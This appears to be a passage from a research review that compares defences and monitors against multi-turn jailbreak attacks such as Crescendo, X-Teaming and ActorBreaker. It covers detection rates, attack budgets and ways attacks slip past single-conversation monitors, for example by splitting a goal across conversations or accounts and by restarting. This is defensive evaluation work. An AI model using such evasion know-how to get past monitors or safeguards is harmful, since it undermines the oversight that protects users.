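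The choice of harmless conversations matters at least as much. In *SafeDream*, they cover the same topics as the attacks. A classifier that scored each turn independently had an AUC of 0.52 on this test set, and shuffling the turns reduced the AUC of SafeDream's own monitor from 0.91 to 0.63. In Hu and colleagues' test, the classifier that ignored message order reached an AUC of 0.96. The two studies use different features, but the contrast suggests that a monitor can detect many of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' test from subject matter and style, whereas in *SafeDream* it has to follow how the conversation develops.

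In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of harmless data directly. They adapted GradSafe, a detector that calculates how the target model's parameters would have to change to make the model start its reply by complying, and compares that change with the one typical of harmful requests. They applied it to groups of consecutive user messages and took the highest score in each conversation.

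On the 537 human attacks in the MHJ dataset, the detector had an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic ones about subjects such as cooking and travel. The AUC fell to 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, matched to the attacks in length. At the threshold that suited the synthetic conversations, the detector flagged more than 90% of the real ones. CRA-Net, also using a threshold set on synthetic data, had a false alarm rate of only 1.8% but caught just 20.7% of the attacks described as human-written.

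Against WildChat, this detector did best when it scored one user message at a time, and its AUC fell as it scored longer groups of messages. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On a second target model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector was close to chance and did best with the full history, so the best amount of context also depends on the target model.

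### Attempted and successful jailbreaks

Jailbreak labels can be based on what the user was trying to do (an attempted jailbreak) or on what the model answered (a successful one). The same monitor can have different detection and false-alarm rates depending on which label is used.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 attacks succeed. A monitor flags 30 of the successful attacks, 30 of the failed ones and 20 of 1,000 harmless conversations.

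| What counts as a jailbreak | Other conversations in the test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any attempt | Harmless | 60% | 2% |
| Success only | Failed attacks and harmless | 75% | 4.7% |
| Success only | Failed attacks | 75% | 50% |

The audit seems to belong in the last row. Pratap and colleagues describe all 6,000 conversations as attacks, so the 3,474 without a jailbreak were apparently failed attacks rather than ordinary chats. The 15.1% flag rate on those conversations would therefore not measure how often the monitor flags harmless users. Across all 6,000 attacks, the monitor flagged 829, or 13.8%, which is just as poor a detection rate.

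Success labels also depend on the target model. Flagging the same four messages could count as catching a jailbreak on DeepSeek-r1 and as a false alarm on OLMo-3.1, even though the user's aim is identical. So a monitor that recognises intent well won't necessarily raise more alarms on the weaker models.

Sheta and colleagues show that including failed attempts can instead make a detector look better. Crescendo succeeded on 149 of their 200 goals, and on those conversations the single-message detector had an AUC of 0.50. Including all 200 raised the AUC to 0.59, because the other 51 runs had crashed and contained only the original harmful request, which is easier to detect.

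Hu and colleagues kept each dataset's own definition, so their 92.1% mixes labels for attempted attacks with labels for successful ones. Success is the better label for a monitor that blocks harmful replies, while attempts matter more if an alarm leads someone to review the account. An early-warning monitor needs both labels because it has to act before anyone knows whether the attack will succeed.

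### When the goal is split across conversations

All three designs monitor only one conversation, so they have too little information if the attacker spreads the goal over several. If each turn of the worked example took place in a new conversation, the sum would start from zero every time and reach 0.4, 0.7, 0, 0.9 and 1.1, all far below the threshold of 2.5.

An operator could carry the score over from one conversation to the next, but would have to store it and link it to an account. A daily user's score would then rise over many unrelated chats, so the operator would also need a rule for reducing old scores. Even then, the monitor could miss an attack split across several accounts. None of the five studies tests attacks that span several conversations, so their detection rates apply only to attacks within a single conversation.

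## Which baseline does best against the same attacks?

Researchers tested ten existing defences against the same multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o. The guard model Qwen3Guard did best, but it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) only from 58.3% to 40.4%. In the same paper, circuit breakers lowered the average ASR on Llama-3-8B from 45.6% to 17.0%, but the researchers never tested the two defences on the same target model.

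### The test on GPT-4o

Gong and colleagues compared their own method, D-Judge, with the ten defences, using five attacks and 159 HarmBench behaviours. D-Judge is a small language model that rewords every reply before the user receives it. The new wording keeps the meaning but makes the reply look more harmful to an automatic scorer. An attacking program that relies on such a scorer then stops too early or bases its next message on misleading feedback.

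| Defence | How it works | Average ASR, five attacks | ASR, X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 40.4% | 58.0% |
| ProAct | Alters replies after signs of refusal, to make the attack stop early | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Backtranslation | Checks a request reconstructed from the reply | 44.6% | 59.1% |
| WildGuard | Guard model | 46.1% | 59.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 48.1% | 62.4% |
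| Neural Barrier Function (NBF) | Conversation monitor | 50.2% | 64.8% |
| Temporal Context Awareness (TCA) | Conversation monitor | 54.2% | 67.7% |
| SmoothLLM | Takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 55.2% | 72.2% |
| D-Judge | Rewords every reply | 8.6% | 17.0% |

The other two baselines were Aligner, a trained model that corrects replies (47.3%), and paraphrasing the user's message (54.6%).

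The order of the leading baselines depends on the mix of attacks. Qwen3Guard did best against Crescendo and ActorBreaker, ProAct against Chain of Attack and X-Teaming, and WildGuard against Foot-in-the-Door. Without Crescendo, ProAct would lead with 34.8% to Qwen3Guard's 36.8%. Backtranslation came third here, but it had no effect on GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' test, which used a stronger attack.

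D-Judge's lead is too large to depend on one attack, but the test favoured it. Gong and colleagues gave all five attacks the same score-guided control, so every attacker relied on the kind of feedback that D-Judge distorts. When X-Teaming ignored the signal to stop, its ASR against D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. D-Judge also doesn't block any responses, so if the target model writes the forbidden text, the attacker still receives its content, reworded.

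The main table also omits how each defence affects harmless users. Gong and colleagues ran the baselines with their original settings and did not adjust them to a common false-alarm rate, so the guard models could have ranked higher with lower thresholds. Qwen3Guard's result could depend heavily on whether it ran in strict or loose mode, which the paper doesn't report.

D-Judge never refuses, but it may lower the quality of answers. On MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations, it lowered GPT-4's score from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, while Aligner lowered it to 8.21. The D-Judge result may overstate the damage, because D-Judge is trained to change how such graders react. On a test of how well models follow checkable instructions, the original model scored 0.77 with or without D-Judge, and 0.39 with Aligner.

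The rewriter also adds about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token reply, because it takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and, in ordinary conversations, needs an average of 1.5 attempts before a rewrite passes an automatic check of its meaning. In a sample of 100 rewrites, people agreed with 90% of those the check had accepted, so some rewrites probably change what the user learns.

### Circuit breakers and the combined defence

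Circuit breakers change the target model's weights, which outside researchers can't do with GPT-4o. Gong and colleagues therefore compared them with D-Judge on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same five attacks:

| Defence | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door | X-Teaming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 59.5% | 23.9% | 32.9% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 18.9% | 23.4% | 14.9% | 15.0% | 12.9% | 17.0% |
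| D-Judge | 9.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% | 14.5% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Both | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The undefended models differ by almost 13 points on average, so we can't conclude from the 17.0% for circuit breakers and the 40.4% for Qwen3Guard that circuit breakers are more than twice as good. The difference also varies by attack, since four of the attacks did worse on Llama-3-8B than on GPT-4o, while Foot-in-the-Door did better.

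Relative reductions are also hard to compare across models. Circuit breakers removed 63% of the successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and Qwen3Guard removed 31% on GPT-4o. D-Judge, the only defence in both tests, removed 77% on Llama-3-8B and 85% on GPT-4o, so a defence's relative effect can vary by model. The gap between circuit breakers and Qwen3Guard is large enough that circuit breakers are probably better, but only a test of Qwen3Guard on Llama-3-8B could confirm this.

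From similar undefended rates, circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's ASR to 18.9% here but only to 54.2% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' smaller study, so either figure alone would be misleading. That study counted attempts rather than goals and ran a different implementation of the attack.

The combined defence did about as well as we would expect if the two methods worked independently. Circuit breakers left 37% of the original successes and D-Judge left 23%, so together they should leave about 9%, which gives

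45.6% × (17.0 / 45.6) × (10.7 / 45.6) ≈ 4.0%

The measured average was 3.0%. Circuit breakers and D-Judge plausibly fail independently, because circuit breakers act on the target model's internal representations and D-Judge acts on the attacker's feedback. Two guard models that read the same text would probably miss many of the same attacks, so adding the second would help less than if their failures were independent. The paper doesn't test any combination of two ordinary baselines, so we can't tell from it whether circuit breakers with Qwen3Guard would come close to 3.0%.

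### The target model can matter more than the defence

Undefended models differ from one another more than most of the defences in the GPT-4o table do. Gong and colleagues ran X-Teaming on four more models. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) gives more recent figures for X-Teaming on 159 HarmBench behaviours, with conversations limited to five turns.

| Target model | Undefended, Gong and colleagues | With D-Judge, Gong and colleagues | Undefended, Wei and colleagues |
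|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 2.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 13.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | – | – | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | – | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 46.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.4% | 7.6% | – |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.1% | 25.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 17.0% | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.6% | 20.1% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.4 without any added defence resisted X-Teaming better than GPT-4o did with D-Judge. A developer still using GPT-4o might gain more from changing the model than from adding any of the baselines. But a recent model isn't necessarily resistant, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had more than three times the ASR of GPT-5.6 Luna.

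The models' ranking also depends on the attack. Under ActorBreaker, Wei and colleagues found rates from 8.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 37.1% for Qwen3-30B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 32.7%.

Defences are harder to compare on a target that already resists most attacks. On GPT-4o, Qwen3Guard removed about a fifth of X-Teaming's successes. If it did the same on GPT-5.4, the attack would fail on only three or four more of the 159 behaviours, which is hard to distinguish from chance. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same proportional reduction would be about 29 behaviours.

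The undefended rate varies between papers, even for the same model and attack. X-Teaming's ASR on undefended Llama-3-8B is 50.6% in Gong and colleagues' test, 85.5% in Rahman and colleagues' and 91% in Wang and colleagues', though Wang and colleagues used different goals. A defended model's ASR therefore has to be compared with the undefended rate from the same experiment.

### Two other comparisons

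Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, introduce a monitor that needs no training. A language model scores the latest message from 1 to 5 for risk. Other prompts check whether the conversation as a whole suggests harmful intent and whether the last reply could help someone cause harm. The monitor then calculates

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αh² + βr²)

where R is the score of the latest message, and α and β are weights. The values h and r come from the checks at the previous turn, and each is zero if its check found nothing. The history counts in full when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1), by half when R = 3, and not at all when R = 5, since the message is then bad enough by itself. The total also rises if it has not fallen over three consecutive turns. Above 3.5, the system refuses the message and every later message in the conversation.

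Ma and colleagues compared THRD with ProAct and with SAGE, which has the model analyse a request for harm before it answers. They used X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores several branches of a conversation. These are the results with HarmBench goals, along with over-refusal on XSTest:

| Target and defence | ASR, X-Teaming | ASR, Tempest | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
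| Llama-3-8B, ProAct | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ProAct | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |

All three defences nearly stopped Tempest, so testing with that attack alone would have shown little difference between them. SAGE refused almost every harmless prompt in the test (last column), so its 17.5% against X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B is a weaker result than it appears on its own.

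THRD has two drawbacks that the table doesn't show. It adds about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen2.5-7B and 22 with Llama-3-8B on a single consumer graphics card. A single false alarm also ends a harmless user's conversation, which XSTest can't measure because it uses only single prompts. The comparison doesn't include any guard model or either of the conversation monitors in the GPT-4o table, so THRD's lead over ProAct and SAGE is weak evidence of how it would rank against those defences.

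Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *TRACE*, running seven attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with 120 harmful behaviours. TRACE trains the model to write an assessment before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, considers both a harmless and a hostile reading of the conversation, and then decides whether to answer fully, answer with limits or decline.

In the table below, the second column of rates covers only the five attacks that Gong and colleagues also used. The last column is the average share of harmless prompts from XSTest and PHTest that the model answered in full.

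| Defence | ASR, seven attacks | ASR, five shared attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 77.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.1% | 55.8% | 90.3% |
| NBF | 50.6% | 63.0% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard, fine-tuned on multi-turn attacks | 44.4% | 44.5% | 87.5% |
| Self-reminder | 44.0% | 44.2% | 61.1% |
| Red-Queen-Guard, preference training on multi-turn attacks | 37.5% | 30.8% | 78.8% |
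| STAIR, trained to reason about safety | 31.4% | 26.2% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 16.2% | 93.3% |

X-Guard is a better baseline than the self-reminder. The two do equally well on ASR, but the self-reminder, which here includes an instruction to consider the whole conversation, made the model answer far fewer harmless prompts. A table like the one for GPT-4o would not have shown this difference.

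TRACE has the best figures in both respects, but Miah and colleagues trained it on conversations from five of the seven attacks. Its lead over STAIR was much smaller on the two they left out: 20.0% to 24.2% against Foot-in-the-Door, and 19.2% to 20.0% against an attack based on analogies, a difference of one tested behaviour. TRACE has a stronger advantage over STAIR there in refusing far fewer harmless prompts.

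### Why did two history-aware detectors trail ordinary guard models?

In the GPT-4o test, NBF and TCA blocked fewer attacks than any of the three guard models, even though both use the conversation history. NBF represents the dialogue as a point in a mathematical space and checks whether the point stays within a region learned from safe conversations. TCA rescores the risk of the whole conversation at each turn.

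One possible reason is that NBF transfers poorly to new attacks. In Miah and colleagues' test, NBF cut the ASR of ActorBreaker from 45.0% to 7.5%, and the ASR of ICON, an attack built around forged documents, from 86.7% to 7.5%. But Chain of Attack still had an ASR of 87.4% against NBF. NBF's lead over Llama Guard in the seven-attack average comes entirely from ICON, which Gong and colleagues didn't use. On the five attacks used in both studies, Llama Guard leads in both.

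But transfer between attacks can't fully explain the results, because NBF protected GPT-4o much less against ActorBreaker, lowering the ASR only from 37.1% to 28.9%. Its effect on GPT-4o was modest for all five attacks, without the extremes that Miah and colleagues found. Either a threshold set too high for GPT-4o's conversations or a detector that transfers poorly between target models would produce this pattern. The original settings may therefore have put NBF at a disadvantage, but we can't check this without its false-alarm rate.

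*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, also reports a partial benefit from NBF. With one attempt per goal, NBF and one other defence lowered the ASR, especially for requests about cyber intrusion, fraud and weapons, but the ASR stayed noticeably above zero on every model tested.

Model size may matter too. The Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard versions in the GPT-4o test have 8 billion parameters and can draw on a language model's general knowledge when they classify text. This explanation is untested because none of these comparisons varies a detector's size while holding its access to the conversation history constant.

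Using the conversation history probably helps a defence rather than weakening it. When Ma and colleagues removed THRD's check of the whole conversation, X-Teaming's ASR on Llama-3-8B rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. When they also removed the check on replies, it reached 33.3%. In a test with Tempest, shuffling the earlier turns raised the ASR only from 0.8% to 1.2%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the content of the history rather than its order.

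*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a conversation monitor outperformed open guard models given the same inputs, while keeping false alarms under control. The monitor extracts 15 kinds of fact from the dialogue, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim, and checks them against ten fixed rules. A rule of the form F(p ∧ Xq) triggers if p is true at some turn and q is true at the next. Every rule requires evidence that the model gave substantial help, so a suspicious question alone can't raise an alarm.

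The GPT-4o result is therefore better evidence about these two detectors and their settings than about reading the history. Gong and colleagues also used the guard models as single-turn detectors, although Qwen3Guard can receive the earlier dialogue. Giving it the full conversation would better test what NBF and TCA add.

### Where the rankings agree

Llama Guard gave little protection against X-Teaming in every comparison that included both. It lowered the attack success rate from 73.0% to 62.4% on GPT-4o and from 90.8% to 89.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, and made no improvement in Wang and colleagues' test. SmoothLLM was also weak against X-Teaming in both tests that included it.

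ProAct's results are surprisingly consistent after adjusting for the different attack success rates without a defence. On HarmBench goals, it prevented 41% of X-Teaming's otherwise successful attacks on GPT-4o, 45% on Llama-3-8B and 37% on Qwen2.5-7B. The first figure comes from Gong and colleagues and the other two from Ma and colleagues. Both groups tested ProAct as a competitor to their own method.

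Training the target model generally lowered the ASR more than adding an outside filter. All three existing trained defences in Miah and colleagues' table did better than Llama Guard and NBF, and circuit breakers had a large effect on Llama-3-8B. Filters still have a practical advantage because they work with models whose weights the developer can't change. With Llama Guard, the share of harmless prompts answered also fell by less than three percentage points.

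D-Judge, THRD and TRACE each came first in the paper that introduced them, but none of those papers tests either of the other two methods. Against X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 1.6% with THRD and 11.3% with D-Judge, but the rate without a defence was 86.7% in the THRD test and 50.6% in the D-Judge test. All three main comparisons used target models from 2024, so the ranking of the baselines on a model such as GPT-5.6 Luna is unknown.

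## How does the attack budget change the comparison?

The attack budget can decide which of two defences looks better. A defence that fails on a small share of attempts at every goal does well when the attacker tries each goal once and badly when the attacker can try fifty times. A small budget can also make a model look well defended. On GPT-4o with no added defence, ActorBreaker's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 64.8% to 30.8% when researchers limited the attack to ten exchanges and didn't let it restart.

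### What an attacker can spend

A budget has several parts, and a limit on one leaves the others open.

| Part of the budget | What it counts | What more of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Messages and replies that stay in one conversation | A more gradual approach |
| Retries | New versions of a message at the same point | Recovery from a refusal |
| Restarts | New conversations for the same goal | Escape from a history full of caution |
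| Sampled strategies | Different plans for reaching the goal | A change of approach |
| Target calls | Every response from the target model | More of any of the above |
| Attacker-model calls | Every response from the model that writes the attack | Better messages without contacting the target |
| Computation | Arithmetic done by all the models involved | Larger models, longer texts and more attempts |

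Suppose an attacker gets answers at turns 1 and 2 and a refusal at turn 3. The attacker backtracks, rewords the turn 3 message and gets an answer. The model then refuses at turn 4, so the attacker starts a new conversation with a different strategy and reaches the goal at the fourth turn of that conversation. The successful transcript has four turns, but the attack used nine calls to the target model, one retry, one restart and two strategies.

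Published limits often leave out part of the attack budget. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow ten turns and ten backtracks, so one "ten-turn" Crescendo attempt could use 20 target calls, and their 20 planned attempts per goal could use 400.

Different attacks in the same study can also have different budgets. Miah and colleagues gave X-Teaming and Crescendo up to three attempts per goal, with at most seven turns per attempt for X-Teaming and ten for Crescendo, or 21 and 30 turns in total. ICON had six attempts, some of which were retries of earlier ones. For Chain of Attack, they counted search iterations because the attack can step back or stay on the same turn, which makes its turn count a poor measure of effort. Their comparison of defences is still fair in this respect if each attack had the same limits against every defence. But their average over seven attacks doesn't correspond to any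 single budget.

### Success within a fixed number of target calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose giving every attack the same number of target calls, B. For goal i, let sᵢ(B) be 1 if any of the first B responses fulfils the goal, and 0 otherwise. With n goals, the success rate at that budget is

ASR@B = (s₁(B) + … + sₙ(B)) / n

so ASR@20 is the share of goals that the attack reaches within 20 target calls. Plotting ASR@B for every B up to the limit gives the ASR-budget curve. If all the points come from the same runs, the curve can't fall as B grows, since a goal reached in five calls also counts at six.

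He and colleagues count each independently generated response as one call, even when one batched request returns several. They stop testing a goal after the first success and record attacker-model calls separately.

The main limit on the attack budget is the number of calls to the target model, partly because every attack on a closed model needs these calls and an experimenter can count them exactly. Real services also restrict calls through quotas, and an operator that detects repeated attacks may suspend the account.

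A study by He and colleagues covered only single-message attacks, in which each call contains just the current prompt. The budget still changed which attack did better. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, a tree search in which a language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 60.5% of the goals within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

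The attack budget for conversations can also be measured in target calls, provided that the total includes every response, even those the attacker later discards. A budget of ten target calls could cover ten separate requests, two five-turn conversations, or one five-turn conversation with five retries.

Papers sometimes reduce the curve to one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that discounts each success by the number of attack steps it took, because a 500-step optimisation and a single rewording can otherwise receive the same credit. The measure counts only queries after the first, so an attack that succeeds immediately counts as zero queries, whereas He and colleagues would count one. The difference is small over 100 calls but matters over five. A discounted score can't show where two curves cross.

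### Two defences that change places

Consider two invented defences. Defence X leaves the attacker a 5% chance of success per attempt on every goal. Defence Y blocks 80% of the goals completely and leaves a 50% chance per attempt on the rest. If the attempts are independent, the success rates after n attempts are

X: 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Y: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Attempts per goal | ASR, Defence X | ASR, Defence Y | Lower ASR |
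|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | X |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.8% | X |
| 5 | 22.6% | 19.4% | Y |
| 10 | 40.1% | 20.0% | Y |
| 50 | 92.3% | 20.0% | Y |

The ranking of X and Y reverses between four and five attempts. Even with accurate measurements, a paper that tested one attempt would recommend X, and a paper that tested ten would recommend Y.

The crossing point also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each attempt is a five-turn conversation with no retries, the ranking reverses between 20 and 25 target calls. X would then look better in a test with ten calls per goal (9.8% versus 15.0%), and Y would look much better in a test with 50 calls per goal.

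A developer who mostly expects casual users to try once might reasonably prefer X. Against someone who wants one particular answer and will keep trying, X is close to useless, whereas Y has a good chance of preventing them from getting it.

For example, Crescendo succeeded in only 7.1% of attempts against circuit breakers on one of the attack goals Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. If that rate were accurate and the attempts independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed would be about 77%.

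The success rate at one attempt doesn't determine the rest of the curve. Suppose every goal in one test has a 50% chance of success per attempt, while in another test the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Both tests have an ASR of 50% at one attempt. After n attempts, the share of goals still unreached is 0.5ⁿ in the first test and 1/(n + 1) in the second. At ten attempts, that is 0.1% compared with 9.1%. The second curve rises more slowly because the easy goals are reached within a few attempts, leaving mostly difficult ones.

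Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in repeated sampling. The success rate grew polynomially with the number of samples when the attacker only drew more samples, but exponentially when the attacker also injected a crafted string into the prompt. So a defence that holds up over 100 repetitions of a plain request may fail much sooner under an attack that makes the success rate grow faster with each added sample.

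Reversals can also occur with a defence in place. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared choosing an attack with and without taking the defence into account, and varied how many test probes the attacker could use to choose. On Qwen 3.8, the remaining risk after eight probes was 0.033 with the defence-aware choice and 0.035 with the other. After 16 probes, the figures were 0.044 and 0.037. All four figures are low, so this reversal matters little in practice. On Gemma 3, the defence-aware choice led by about 0.3 at every budget.

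### Averages and unfinished attacks

He and colleagues also report the average number of target calls per goal. They count a successful attack as the number of calls it took and a failed one as the full B calls. A higher average usually means that the attacker had to work harder, but the average also depends on B. Under Defence Y, it is 8.4 calls with a budget of 10 and 40.4 with a budget of 50.

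With the larger budget, 40 of those 40.4 attempts go on the goals that Y blocks completely. The experimenter would like to find out whether these goals are really out of reach without spending most of the money on them, but even 50 failures in a row don't prove it. Under Defence X, where no goal is safe, all 50 attempts would still fail by chance on about 8% of the goals.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen. Here the event is the first unsafe answer, and the time is the number of samples drawn. If the experimenter stops after 50 samples without an unsafe answer, we know only that the time is more than 50. The paper optimises how samples are divided among prompts to make the estimates more precise.

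A simple version shows how uneven spending can still give a fair curve. Suppose an attack on 100 goals reaches 40 within 20 calls. The experimenter picks 30 of the other 60 at random and continues to 50 calls, and the attack reaches ten of them. A third of the remaining goals therefore fall between 20 and 50 calls, and the estimate of ASR@50 is

1 − 0.6 × (2/3) = 60%

Simply counting the successes would give 50%, because it treats the 30 goals the experimenter dropped as failed attacks. Dropping goals saves 900 calls, but it works only if the experimenter chooses them at random. Continuing with the most promising goals would make the estimate too high.

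### What a smaller budget did to five attacks

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to find out how much of an attack's reported success comes from its method and how much from its budget and judge. They divide each attack into five parts, so that an experimenter can change one and keep the rest: the overall strategy, message writing, revision of failed messages, reply scoring, and the rule for when to continue, retry, restart or stop. The same attacker model, Qwen-2.5-32B, writes the messages for every attack.

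In the budget experiment, they ran five attacks in two settings, both with at most five turns per conversation. The larger setting followed the attacks' original papers and allowed up to 50 interactions per goal. An interaction is one exchange with the target model, together with the scoring and the decision about what to do next. The smaller setting allowed ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. These were the main changes for each attack:

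| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | Up to 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Ten retries per turn | Three retries per turn |
| Chain of Attack | Best of three prepared sequences | One sequence |
| ActorBreaker | Five sequences, each from a different starting connection | One sequence |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Three prepared ladders, merged into one | One ladder |
| X-Teaming | Ten strategies | One strategy |

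None of the target models had an added defence. Each cell below gives the ASR in the larger setting, then in the smaller one:

| Target model | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% → 79.3% | 92.5% → 80.5% | 64.8% → 30.8% | 86.8% → 79.3% | 87.9% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% → 24.8% | 81.1% → 45.9% | 35.2% → 15.1% | 71.1% → 65.4% | 56.6% → 31.8% |
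| Llama-3-70B | 72.3% → 73.0% | 97.5% → 84.3% | 59.8% → 23.9% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 89.9% → 69.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0% → 57.9% | 83.7% → 62.9% | 52.2% → 25.2% | 93.1% → 88.7% | 76.6% → 45.3% |

With the smaller attack budget, ActorBreaker lost at least half its successes on every model, while Crescendo hardly changed. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming beat Crescendo by almost 14 percentage points with the larger budget but trailed it by almost eight with the smaller one. Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o rose five points with the smaller budget, but that is only eight of the 159 behaviours, and the two settings were separate runs, so chance could easily account for the rise.

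Averaged over the five attacks, the ASR was 13 points lower in the smaller setting than in the larger one on GPT-4o, and 17 points lower on GPT-5. Qwen3Guard, the best existing defence in Gong and colleagues' test on GPT-4o, lowered the average by 18 points. A researcher who compared an undefended model in the larger setting with a defended one in the smaller setting would credit the defence with the entire drop caused by the change in setting.

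The budget could also explain much of why papers report different attack success rates for the same undefended model. Published success rates for X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B range from 50.6% to 91%, and Zhang and colleagues got 45.3% and 76.6% by changing only the attack's settings. Their rates here rely on each attack's own judge, and some fall sharply when a success counts only if other judges agree.

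ActorBreaker's results also show that attempts are more likely to succeed on some goals than on others. With one sequence, it succeeded on 30.8% of the goals on GPT-4o. If each independent sequence had that chance on every goal, five would succeed on 84% of the goals, but the measured rate in the larger setting was 64.8%. Some goals evidently resist every sequence, so the curve flattens earlier than Defence X's but much later than Defence Y's.

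### Retries, restarts and hidden calls

Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments helps to separate retries from restarts. It allowed 20 interactions but still no restarts. Together with the two earlier settings, it gives three points for X-Teaming:

| Target model | 10 interactions, no restarts | 20 interactions, no restarts | 50 interactions, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
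| GPT-5 | 31.8% | 32.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.2% | 74.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.3% | 47.8% | 76.6% |

Most of the gain on three of the four models came with the move to 50 interactions, when X-Teaming could also restart with new strategies. Doubling the interactions without restarts added less than three points on GPT-5 and Llama-3-8B. An evaluation that forbids restarts may miss most of the gain this attack would get from a larger budget. Confirming this would require a test with 50 interactions and no restarts, because these results don't separate the effect of restarts from the effect of more interactions.

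Zhang and colleagues' count may also leave out some target calls. Chain of Attack compares each reply with one that the target model generates without the conversation history, which takes an extra call. If the limit of ten interactions doesn't include these extra calls, the attack could make up to 20 target calls. Foot-in-the-Door contacts the target model directly to check whether it will refuse the opening message. Zhang and colleagues removed that check from a later experiment because it bypassed their framework, but the budget experiment still allowed two such attempts in its smaller setting. Both attacks may therefore have had a somewhat larger budget than the others. The rule from He and colleagues would count all of these calls.

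Attacker-model calls are separate from target calls. Chain of Attack may draft several versions of a message and send only the one that scores best. This uses one target call regardless of the number of drafts, and the defence cannot detect the rejected drafts because they are never sent.

### Is a gradual conversation just repeated attempts?

If most of a multi-turn attack's success came from having more tries, a defence would need to deal with repetition rather than gradual escalation. Li and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, is partial evidence against this, because a gradual build-up did far better than repetition within one conversation. But the earlier refusals in the history may have made repetition less effective, and repetition across fresh conversations might have done better.

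We can estimate how much better. On GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded for 12% of goals, so five independent fresh requests per goal would succeed for at most

1 − 0.88⁵ = 47%

of goals, and for fewer if some goals are harder than others. Matching the build-up's 71% would take at least ten fresh requests. The same calculation for Llama-3.3-70B gives at least 12. Plain resampling could therefore account for much of the gap if the gradual conversations were long, but not if they took about five calls. A fair control would give fresh single requests exactly as many target calls as each conversation used.

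Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attack needs a new plan for each restart or can reuse the same plan and let chance vary the messages. They compared Crescendo's way of writing messages, which follows one general scheme, with X-Teaming's, which starts each run from a different strategy. Both used X-Teaming's rules for revising messages and moving on. They increased the randomness of the model that wrote Crescendo's messages so that repeated runs would differ.

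With up to 15 runs per goal, Crescendo's success rate rose quickly in the first few runs and X-Teaming's rose more gradually, but they ended at similar levels. X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied. On GPT-4o, the average similarity between opening messages from different runs was 0.77 for X-Teaming and 0.81 for Crescendo. Averaged over all turns, the figures were 0.81 and 0.82, so conversations that started differently tended to become more alike.

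More interactions didn't help Crescendo in the budget experiment because its implementation doesn't restart. The same message writer improved a lot with repeated runs. A defence that does well against Crescendo with 50 interactions may therefore still fail against a persistent attacker. The comparison counted runs rather than target calls, so it doesn't show which way of writing messages needs fewer calls.

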